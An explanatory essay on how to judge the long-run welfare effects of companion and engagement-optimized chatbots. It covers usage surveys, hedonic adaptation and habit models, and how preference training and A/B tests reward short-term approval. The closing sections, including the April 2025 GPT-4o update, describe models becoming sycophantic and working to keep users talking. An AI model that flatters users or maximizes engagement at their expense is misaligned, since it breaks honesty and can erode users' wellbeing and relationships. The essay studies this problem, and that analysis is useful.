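# Judging the Long-Run Welfare Effects of Companion and Engagement-Optimized AI

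## What is being judged, and what is a lasting welfare effect?

A companion AI is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products only for that purpose, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT also becomes a companion AI when someone confides in it. People often like these products at once, which companies can see from ratings and return visits. It is harder to find out whether the same people are better off six months later. To answer that, we need a view of what makes a life go well and a way of knowing how the users would have fared without the chatbot.

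### The products

Dedicated companion apps are the easiest to recognise. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), Autonomy's report on young people in the UK, describes them as artificial personas that run on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), often with a human-like avatar, an adjustable personality and a long-term memory. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are popular examples. Romance is only part of this market. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that romantic and sexual sites received 30% of monthly visits to companion sites worldwide, and 44% in the UK. Visitors to romantic and sexual sites had shorter sessions and returned less often than visitors to mixed sites, which combine romance with coaching and personal support.

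General assistants are harder to classify, because the product is the same whatever the user does with it. Someone may open ChatGPT to fix a cover letter and end up talking about a divorce, and the interface doesn't show when the assistant has become a companion.

The third category is assistants that a company has tuned for approval or return visits. This is engagement optimization, which means training or selecting a product to increase how much, how long or how often people use it. The category overlaps with the other two, since a company can tune a romance app or a homework helper this way. Training on users' reactions can also make an assistant flattering even if nobody intended it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Imagining the Digital Future Center survey of Americans who use chatbots for personal purposes or amusement, found that 35% said their chatbot at times agrees with them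 too much, and 27% said it at times wants to keep them talking. These are users' impressions and don't establish how any company trained its model.

### How many people use them

Survey estimates of the share of people who use AI for companionship range from 4% to about a third. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from a chatbot.

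Three months later, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put the figure at 27% of adult internet users. The center counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain oneself. Pew found that 25% of adults use chatbots for fun or entertainment, so that purpose alone could account for most of the 27%. The Elon survey is more useful for showing which products these people use. Among them, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, so a study limited to dedicated apps would miss most of them.

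The pattern is similar in Britain. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults in which 31% of regular users turned to language models for personal and emotional support, while only a small minority talked to characters on companion apps and websites. Still, Autonomy estimates that English-language companion apps have over 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users worldwide, so roughly a quarter of monthly users open one on a given day.

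In the widest recent survey of young people, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in sixteen countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate that companionship as middling than as good or poor. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else explains both.

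The 33% is uncertain because Gallup used nonprobability online samples in fourteen of the sixteen countries, as FingerLakes1.com notes in *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026). These samples were not drawn at random from the population, and people who answer online surveys may well use AI more than their peers. McClain, Anderson and colleagues found lower figures in Pew's autumn 2025 survey of American teenagers aged 13 to 17, of whom 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. An Ipsos BVA poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland asked a broader question and found that nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) adds that 51% found it easy to discuss mental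 health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists.

Personal conversations can make up a small share of messages even when many users have them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages involved relationships or personal reflection. If ten users each send 98 messages about work and two about their marriage, only 2% of the messages are personal, but all ten users have confided in the chatbot.

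### What counts as faring well

The welfare effect of a product is a difference between two lives. Write W₁(t) for how well a person fares at time t with the product, and W₀(t) for how well the same person would have fared at that time without it. The effect is then

E(t) = W₁(t) − W₀(t).

A lasting effect is one where E(t) is still above or below zero months after the person started, once the novelty has worn off. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, so study designs try to get around this problem. The formula also does not specify what W measures, which philosophers have never agreed on.

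Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and competence, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Survey researchers often use a fourth standard, life satisfaction, which is a person's own judgement of how their life is going as a whole.

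Tomas, an invented user, is 29 and has moved to a new city for work. He talks to a companion app for an hour every evening. Without it, he would have watched television six evenings a week and gone to a climbing club on the seventh, and by spring he would have made two friends there.

Suppose Tomas would rate the hour with the app at 7 out of 10 for pleasantness, television at 5 and the climbing club at 8. On a hedonist's count, he gains two points on each of the six evenings when the app replaces television and loses one on the evening when it replaces the club, so he is 11 points a week ahead. But the count must also include his other waking hours. If having no friends to see made twelve hours of his weekend one point less pleasant, the gain would be gone, and a survey at the end of each chat would not detect the loss.

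The app does worse on life satisfaction. Tomas moved partly in the hope of making friends, so he rates his life as a whole 6 in a survey, where he would otherwise have rated it 7. Desire theorists would disagree about the app. Tomas wants his evening chat and gets it, but he also wants someone to ring him on a Saturday, and a theorist who counts only the desires he would have if he saw both futures clearly might give the second desire more weight. On an objective list, he has lost two friendships, though he may have gained some competence if he used the app to rehearse an awkward talk with his manager. That gain is realistic, since the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people who practised a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to have it.

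An evaluator has to say which of these things a study measured, but doesn't have to settle the philosophy first. In the Elon survey, 77% of users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, which is evidence about pleasure shortly after use. The survey also found that 24% would miss it a lot, which is closer to evidence about desire, and neither figure measures how many friends the respondents have.

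### What people choose and how life feels

Economists usually infer people's welfare from their choices, which avoids the question of what welfare consists in. If Tomas opens the app every evening when he could do something else, they infer that he is better off for it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that this confuses two meanings of "utility": decision utility, the weight an option carries in someone's choices, and experienced utility, how good or bad life feels as the person lives through it. If u(t) is the feeling at moment t, the experienced utility of a period of length T is the sum over all its moments, ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

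How people judge an experience afterward can differ from how it felt at the time, even in very simple cases. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds as the water warmed by about a degree. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one and some extra, yet most volunteers chose the longer one when asked which they would repeat. They seem to have chosen based on their memory of the trials, and the longer one had a milder ending.

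Choosing to use a chatbot can also be a misleading sign of welfare in other ways. People may open an app out of habit, wrongly predict how they will feel afterwards, or keep wanting something they no longer like. They may also fail to foresee hedonic adaptation, in which a lasting change affects their emotions less over time. Return visits measure decision utility, so a company that tracks them learns what people choose but has to guess whether the app makes them better off.

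There is still a fair case for relying on people's choices. Tomas knows things about his evenings that no researcher does, and people reasonably choose things for reasons other than pleasure. An evaluator who overrides his choices because his mood scores are flat is assuming that only pleasure counts toward his welfare. It seems best to treat choices as one kind of evidence, and to trust them less where people choose quickly and the harms appear late.

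### Trials, panels and the size of an effect

Nobody can watch Tomas live both lives, so researchers compare groups. In a randomized trial, they assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck and a later difference can be attributed to the condition. The Association for Psychological Science describes a trial that Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues ran with university students. Some students talked to a supportive chatbot, some talked to a randomly chosen fellow student, and some wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did.

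Results usually come in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Suppose researchers recruit 400 adults and draw lots to give 200 of them a companion app. Three months later everyone fills in a loneliness questionnaire that runs from 20 to 80. The app group averages 48 and the other group 50, and within each group the SD is 10, so about two thirds of people score within 10 points of their group's average. The effect is

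(48 − 50) / 10 = −0.2 SD.

This modest change would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 42nd percentile for loneliness. A randomly chosen app user would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group about 56% of the time. The estimate is also rough, because with 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to about 0.4 SD.

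A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly without assigning anyone to use or avoid the product. It is cheaper to run for a long time, and it includes people who chose the product themselves, but its results are harder to interpret. Suppose app users average 50 on the same questionnaire and non-users 44. A single survey would show that users are six points lonelier but not why, as with the association Gallup found. If a second survey some months later finds users at 47 and non-users still at 44, the app appears to have helped. But people may well start using a companion when they are loneliest, such as after a move or a breakup, and many would have recovered anyway. If these users would have dropped to 46 without the app, it left them a point lonelier.

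Repeated surveys at least show the order of changes. Dunnigan Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. They found that emotional isolation predicted more use of chatbots for company, and that more use predicted greater isolation four months later. The second finding is hard to explain if the only link is that loneliness drives people to chatbots. But a third factor, such as a failing marriage, could have increased both.

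### Minutes and months

A user can click a thumbs-up seconds after a reply and rate the whole chat when it ends, and the company knows by the next day whether that user came back. This short-term feedback arrives in time to shape the next version of the product, but the outcomes that differ between Tomas's two lives take much longer to appear.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a large French trial that followed 12,365 adults for 28 days and had half of them hold personal conversations with chatbots. The participants enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family. Anyone who judged the chatbots by the participants' ratings would have called them a success. Even 28 days is short compared with the four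 months between measurements in Folk and Dunn's panel, but a company that waited four months for results might have replaced the model by then.

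## How far do people adapt, and why can use outlast enjoyment?

Hedonic adaptation is the weakening of people's feelings about a lasting change. Evidence now shows that people adapt a lot to some changes and very little to others. For about thirty years, many psychologists used to think adaptation was close to complete. If they had been right, a chatbot could not make anyone happier or unhappier for long. People also sometimes keep using a product after they have stopped enjoying it.

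### The hedonic treadmill

The idea of a hedonic treadmill came from research on perception. Someone who has lifted light boxes all morning finds a medium one heavy. The psychologist Harry Helson called the weight that feels neutral the adaptation level, and argued that each new weight shifts it. Brickman and Campbell (1971), in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, applied this to happiness. They thought people judge what they have against their own past, other parts of their lives and especially what others have. A good thing pleases people while it exceeds that standard, but it also raises the standard, so staying happy would take an endless supply of better things. They called this the hedonic treadmill. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, quote one of its odder implications, that "the happiest adult is one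 who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein put the idea into equations in 1999. Let Xₜ be how good a person's circumstances are in week t, and Aₜ the level the person is used to. With the letters slightly changed, the equations are

Aₜ = r·Xₜ₋₁ + (1 − r)·Aₜ₋₁

uₜ = k + f(Xₜ − Aₜ)

Here r is the speed of adaptation, between 0 and 1, and uₜ is how the person feels. The function f turns the gap between circumstances and expectations into a feeling, and k is any pleasure that doesn't depend on comparison.

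Tomas, the invented newcomer to a city, rates an evening of television at 5 and an evening with his companion app at 7. He is used to television, so A starts at 5. If r is ½, k is 0 and f leaves the gap unchanged, his first week with the app feels like +2, the second like +1 and the third like +½. Within two months he barely notices the difference. If company is also good in itself, so that k is ½, his feeling settles at ½ instead of zero.

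If the developer shuts the app down, television, which once felt neutral to Tomas, feels like −2 because he is used to something close to 7. Avoiding that drop gave him a reason to keep the app even after it stopped pleasing him. But the size of the drop depends on how he adapted. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguished a shift in the adaptation level from desensitization, in which the level stays the same and the person reacts less to any difference. If Tomas were desensitized, he would get little from the app and wouldn't miss it much. His enjoyment ratings would fall in about the same way in both cases, so the ratings alone can't show what he would lose by stopping.

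The most famous evidence for the treadmill is a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 others. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less happy, but still above the midpoint of the scale. In an influential 1984 review, Ed Diener summarised the study as finding that the winners were no happier, and the victims no less happy, than anyone else.

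The data don't support that summary. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that the accident victims were about 0.75 SD less happy than the comparison group, a large difference. With 22 people in each group, the margin of error for the winners is about 0.6 SD either way, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile gain. The researchers also measured everyone only once, so they couldn't observe adaptation. The accident victims might, for instance, have been unusually cheerful and outgoing beforehand. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) adds that most of the lottery prizes were too small to change a life.

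### What happened when researchers followed people for years

Large panel studies made better tests possible. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used twenty annual waves of a German panel, with over 130,000 yearly answers to a question about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. For unemployment, they estimated

LSᵢₜ = αᵢ + controls + θ₀U₀ᵢₜ + θ₁U₁ᵢₜ + … + θ₅U₅ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

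LSᵢₜ is the life satisfaction of person i in year t, and αᵢ is that person's usual level, so the equation compares different years of the same person's life. U₀ equals 1 if the person has been out of work for less than a year, U₁ if for one to two years, and so on up to five years or more. ε is whatever the equation doesn't explain. The later θs should shrink towards zero if people adapt, but the θs should all be about equally negative if unemployment "starts off bad and pretty much stays bad", as Clark and colleagues put it.

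The estimated effect of unemployment on life satisfaction stayed negative, with at most some easing after five years. For the other five events (marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off), the data were consistent with complete adaptation. Widowhood caused the deepest drop, but most of it had gone after two years. The effect of being laid off, which is a single event, passed quickly, but people did not get used to being unemployed, which continues day after day.

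Clark and colleagues also found that people's feelings changed before the events happened. Men who would lose their jobs were already less satisfied up to four years earlier, and satisfaction fell similarly before divorce. So a researcher who uses the year before a divorce as the baseline will mistake recovery from a bad marriage for adaptation to being single.

Other researchers interpret the panel data less optimistically. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a 2007 review by the psychologist Richard Lucas, concludes that divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability are associated with lasting changes in well-being. Lucas also co-wrote the 2008 paper, so the disagreement, which is still unresolved, is mostly about statistical methods and data. Luhmann and Intelisano judge that, on average, people adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a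 few years, and to bereavement more slowly.

An event can have a lasting effect on life satisfaction even when satisfaction returns fully to its earlier level. In 2012, Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Lucas confirmed that people who marry drift back to their earlier life satisfaction. But when they compared these people with similar people who stayed single, they found that the single people had declined over the same years. Marriage seems to have kept the married people more satisfied than they would otherwise have been. In the notation W₁(t) − W₀(t) for the effect of a change, W₁ had returned to its old value, but W₀ had fallen below it.

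Lucas followed people in German and British panels from years before the onset of a disability to years after. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 SD, depending on the panel and the severity of the disability, and recovered little. Replication Index objects that many of them were older people whose health was still getting worse. People whose health declines each year may keep adapting without their life satisfaction recovering. Some evidence supports this objection. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (2010) covers only German men aged 21 to 58, and finds that their life satisfaction did return over time. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, which uses a British panel with 9,543 people who developed a long-standing illness or disability, finds a large drop in life satisfaction followed by a partial recovery. Adaptation could also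 be hidden when a developer improves a chatbot every few weeks, because users' enjoyment could stay steady even as they adapt to each version.

The best evidence on good fortune comes from *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), which surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. It compared players within groups in which chance alone had decided who won how much, as in a randomized trial. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small effect lasted, and was if anything larger, at 0.058 SD, among people who had won at least 11 years earlier.

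Lindqvist and colleagues took this to mean that winners adapt little over the period studied, but warned that early and late winners may differ in other ways. Nobody was surveyed in the first five years after winning, so winners may have been far happier at first and lost most of that gain before the survey. The study is good evidence that people don't fully adapt to money, but it didn't measure how much of the initial gain in happiness lasted.

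### Different people, different measures

People vary a lot in how far they adapt, and averages hide this. Lucas, Clark and colleagues, in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years through marriages and bereavements. On average they returned towards their earlier life satisfaction, but those who had reacted most strongly at first were still far from it years later. Personality seems to explain some of this variation. In *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011), a study of 307 people who became disabled, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 SD more satisfied after four years than moderately disagreeable ones.

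People who start with low well-being may also follow a different course from others. In *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Long-Term Trajectories of Individuals' Well-Being*, Wollast, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tracked 45,160 New Zealand adults for 13 years on life satisfaction, self-esteem, social support and belonging. Most changed little, but those who changed most had started low and got worse. This counts against the idea that everyone returns to a comfortable set point. Lonely users of a companion AI may also need a different comparison from the average user, since some of them would have declined without the product.

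The answer also depends on whether researchers ask people how they evaluate their lives or how they feel. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, pooled longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people and eight family and work events. They found that most events had stronger and more consistent effects on life evaluations than on feelings. *A Lifespan Perspective on Subjective Well-Being* adds, from the same data, that feelings generally returned to their starting point sooner.

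The Swedish lottery results loosely fit this pattern. Lindqvist and colleagues estimated that each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD and happiness by 0.016 SD, and they could not distinguish the happiness effect from zero. But the margin of error for happiness is wide enough to include 0.037 as well, so we can't conclude that money improved winners' opinion of their lives without improving their moods.

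A gain in satisfaction with one part of life can outlast the gain in satisfaction with life as a whole. In a randomized trial in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, Sebastian Galiani and colleagues studied very poor families who received prefabricated houses to replace shacks made of cardboard and tin. According to Replication Index, the families became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed so. They were also more satisfied with their quality of life at first, but that gain had gone within about 28 months, even though a better house still keeps the rain out after two years. One plausible explanation is that people judge their life as a whole by whatever is on their minds, and they soon stop thinking about a sound roof unless someone asks about it. The families may also have changed how they used the rating scale, which researchers call scale recalibration.

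### What speeds adaptation up and slows it down

Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky's hedonic adaptation prevention model describes two ways the happiness from a good change can fade. The events that follow from the change may stir less emotion each time, or the person may come to expect them and start wanting more. Luhmann and Intelisano give the example of someone who spends a whole pay rise on dinners at one kind of restaurant, enjoys each dinner a little less, and soon finds ordinary restaurants disappointing. The model implies that both processes should be slower if the person experiences variety and continues to notice and savour the good change. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky found some initial support for this in a short longitudinal study in 2012.

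This helps explain several of the findings above. A house stays the same and demands little attention, so people stop noticing it. Bills and questions from relatives keep reminding people that they are unemployed. A companion AI varies its replies and brings up new topics, which should slow adaptation, but users may tire of a voice that is warm and agreeable in the same way every night.

Interruptions also affect adaptation. In experiments published in 2008, Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis had people listen to an irritating noise or sit on a massage cushion, with or without a short break. The break made the noise more irritating and the massage more enjoyable, because people had partly lost their adaptation when the experience resumed. Most people expected the opposite and would have chosen to take their breaks from the noise. Similarly, a user who goes without a chatbot for a weekend may enjoy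 it more on Monday than if they had kept using it, but this doesn't show that the product has become better for them.

### How well people foresee this

People are often bad at predicting how they will adapt. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert showed this in 2003 with students whose university assigned them to dormitories by lottery, so happier students couldn't pick the better buildings. Before the draw, students predicted that they would be much happier a year later in a desirable dormitory than in an undesirable one. A year later, the residents of both were about equally happy. Gilbert and colleagues had earlier found something similar among academics, who overestimated how long they would be unhappy after being refused tenure.

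Two explanations for these errors have the most support. People imagining a future event focus on it and forget what else will happen that week. They also underestimate how good they are at making sense of disappointments. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the errors are smaller than these studies suggest, because researchers often asked people to predict how they would feel about an event but later asked how they felt in general, which gives a lower figure. When the questions matched, people's predictions were considerably more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that plenty of studies with matching questions still find the error. The safest conclusion seems to be that people often overestimate how long a feeling will last, though the typical size of the error is uncertain.

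Users of companion AI can overestimate how long both good and bad feelings will last. A delighted new user may pay for a year's subscription because they expect the delight to last. Someone who has just been through a breakup may expect to be lonely for a year, and build a routine around a chatbot to relieve loneliness that would have faded by itself.

Evidence also suggests that people underestimate how much they would enjoy human company. Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger on the train and others to sit in solitude. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey, though a separate group of commuters predicted that solitude would be more pleasant. If people expect too little from strangers, they may turn to a chatbot even when they would enjoy human company more.

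### Why people keep using what they no longer enjoy

A user who predicts badly at the start could still stop once the pleasure has gone, but people often don't. There are several explanations for this, and what we can infer from continued use depends on which is right.

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting and liking. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions of rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. In a later experiment, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine into one of these regions. Those rats worked much harder for sugar when they were given a cue for it, but showed no more pleasure when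 they tasted it. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive to cues, so addicted people can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less.

Most of the evidence on cues and wanting comes from animals and from drugs that act on dopamine directly. It doesn't establish that a phone notification works as the same kind of cue, or that a conversation has the same effect as a drug. The safer conclusion is that how much people want something can differ from how much they like it, so researchers who measure only one can't assume the other.

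Richard Solomon and John Corbit's 1974 opponent-process theory gives a different explanation. They held that any strong feeling sets off an opposite one, which is slower to start and slower to fade. Pleasure peaks soon after an experience begins and then settles at a lower level. When the experience stops, the opposite feeling remains for a while before fading. Luhmann and Intelisano give the example of a couple on an early date, who are thrilled when they meet, content after an hour and miserable when they part. A researcher would reach very different conclusions depending on whether they asked about the couple's mood at the start of the evening, just after it or three days later.

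Solomon and Corbit also thought that the opposite feeling grows with repetition, while the original one doesn't. Suppose a first conversation with a chatbot gives 10 units of pleasure and sets off 2 units of the opposite feeling. The user feels +8 during the chat and −2 afterwards. If the opposite feeling has grown to 8 after some months, the user feels only +2 during the chat and −8 afterwards. They now use the chatbot mostly to relieve a bad feeling caused by earlier use. The theory also applies in reverse to things that are unpleasant at first. Novice parachutists are terrified before they jump, while experienced ones are only a little anxious but feel elated for hours afterwards.

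Economists have a way of writing down how past use changes present use. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a model in 1988 in which each person carries a stock of past consumption. A simple version is

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)·Sₜ + cₜ

uₜ = cₜ − ½cₜ² + b·cₜ·Sₜ − g·Sₜ

Here cₜ is how many hours the person uses the product each evening in week t, and Sₜ is the habit stock, the use built up from earlier weeks. A share δ of the stock disappears each week. The person's welfare that week is uₜ, measured so that someone who never starts has 0. The terms cₜ − ½cₜ² mean that the first hour is worth more than the second. b is how much past use raises the value of present use, and g is how much past use lowers welfare however much the person uses the product that week.

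If Tomas considers only the current week, he picks the hours that maximize uₜ, which gives cₜ = 1 + b·Sₜ. Let δ be 0.5, b be 0.25 and g be 0.6. In his first week he uses the app for one hour an evening, and his welfare is 0.5. In the second week his use rises to an hour and a quarter, and his welfare falls to 0.18. By the third week it is slightly below zero. He eventually settles at two hours an evening and a welfare of −0.4, so he is worse off than if he had never started.

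But he has no reason to stop on any particular evening. With his stock at 4, a week without the app would give him −2.4, and a week with it −0.4. The app now improves his evenings by 2 units, compared with half a unit when he began. If asked whether it made him feel better, he could truthfully say yes, and more firmly than in his first week. If he stopped, the first three weeks would be worse than if he had carried on. From the fourth week he would be better off, and after about twelve weeks he would have made up what he lost.

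Becker and Murphy assumed that people, unlike this short-sighted consumer, foresee how a habit will grow and choose the best plan for their whole lives. Given these numbers, a patient Tomas who did that would never open the app. If they are right about real people, anyone with a strong habit has already taken its harms into account, and an evaluator has little reason to object. In support of this view, Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found in 1994 that people smoke less when cigarettes are going to become more expensive, as people who look ahead would. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found a similar response to announced tax rises in 2001. But they also showed that people who look ahead and still give the present too much weight would behave the same way, so the smoking data don't show that smokers are doing what is best for them.

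Projection bias is another reason to doubt the far-sighted consumer. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used the term in 2003 for the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In their model, a person whose stock is now S′ predicts the welfare they will get from c hours when the stock is S as

(1 − α)·u(c, S) + α·u(c, S′)

where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who can't imagine feeling any different. There is evidence for this outside the laboratory. Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang found that people who ordered winter clothing from a catalogue on a very cold day were more likely to send it back.

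Let α be 0.5. Before Tomas starts, his stock is 0, and he predicts that giving up the app at a stock of 4 would feel like −1.2 in the first week, when it would really feel like −2.4. He thinks the habit will be easy to drop, so he sees little risk in trying the app. Once he has the habit, the same bias leads him to predict that life after a full recovery would feel like −1.2, when it would really feel like 0, so carrying on at −0.4 looks like the better choice.

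### Four paths over time

The habit model can also describe people whom a product affects very differently. The table gives illustrative numbers for four combinations of b and g, again with δ at 0.5. All four users start at one hour an evening with a welfare of 0.5, so nobody could tell them apart in the first week.

| Path | b | g | Hours an evening, later | Gain from using it tonight, later | Welfare, later |
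|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading pleasure | −0.25 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Dependence | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Displacement | 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Growing benefit | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

When the pleasure fades, the user gets bored, uses the product less and keeps a small benefit. If they stop, they lose only that benefit. This is the ordinary hedonic treadmill, and the only harm is wasted money if the user paid in advance.

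A person who is dependent on a product keeps seeking it and feels worse without it. Robinson and Berridge's theory would allow a worse case, in which the person still wants the product after it has stopped bringing even relief.

Displacement means that the product takes the place of other activities, such as seeing friends. The user may enjoy every session as much as the first and feel no stronger pull than at the start. Meanwhile, existing friends stop calling or new friendships never form. People may find displacement especially hard to notice in their own lives, because nothing about the product has got worse and they never meet the friends they would have made.

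A growing benefit can look unimpressive at first. Someone who uses a chatbot to rehearse difficult conversations may find it dull after a few weeks, and open it less often because they now manage the conversations without it. Their hours and enjoyment are the same as those of the bored user in the table, but their welfare is four times as high because of what they can now do without the app.

Real users will often be on more than one path. For example, a man who practises for a job interview with a chatbot in March may get a better job, but by June he may be talking to it until two in the morning and have fewer friends.

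## Why can ratings, clicks and return visits mislead?

Companies often change a model before the paths of the four users in the table above would have diverged. In less than a year, for example, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Companies therefore choose between versions mostly based on short-term feedback.

### How a reaction becomes behavior

A company first trains a language model on a vast amount of text and then on examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

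One way to learn what users like is to show them two replies and ask which is better. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on the results. Early versions trained this way improved little on the company's tests of science and reasoning. Users choose as soon as they have read the replies, so their choice reflects only a minute or two of experience.

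No company can ask people about every reply, so it trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The usual kind gives each reply a score r, and predicts that people will prefer reply A to reply B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose users pick the more flattering of two replies 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the flattering reply about 0.4 higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring replies. Flattery can then end up in nearly every reply, even though users preferred the less flattering one 40% of the time.

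Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that each thumbs-up or thumbs-down click concerns a single reply, so the reward model has to predict approval instead of a choice between two replies. People click within seconds or minutes, and only if they feel like it. They are judging answers to their own questions. John Schulman, a researcher Lambert quotes, thinks sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests) probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. For example, someone who has just shared a poem has more reason than a hired rater to enjoy praise of it.

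A reward model trained on these reactions can't account for later effects that the reactions don't reflect. It may give a warm reply the same high score on the first evening and on the hundredth, even if the user has stopped seeing friends by then.

The company next runs a live A/B test, giving a new version to a small, randomly chosen group and comparing it with the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. An A/B test is a randomized trial, so it can show that the new version caused a difference. But a two-week test measures only two weeks of effects, and counting return visits shows only whether people came back in that time.

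### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

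A small change in weights can make training favor flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the candid reply wins. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the flattering reply wins, 0.69 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's teams traced a similar problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

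Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, report that engineers made many candidate versions of a model and tried a handful on users in A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and to keep the conversation going. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and it chose to release the model.

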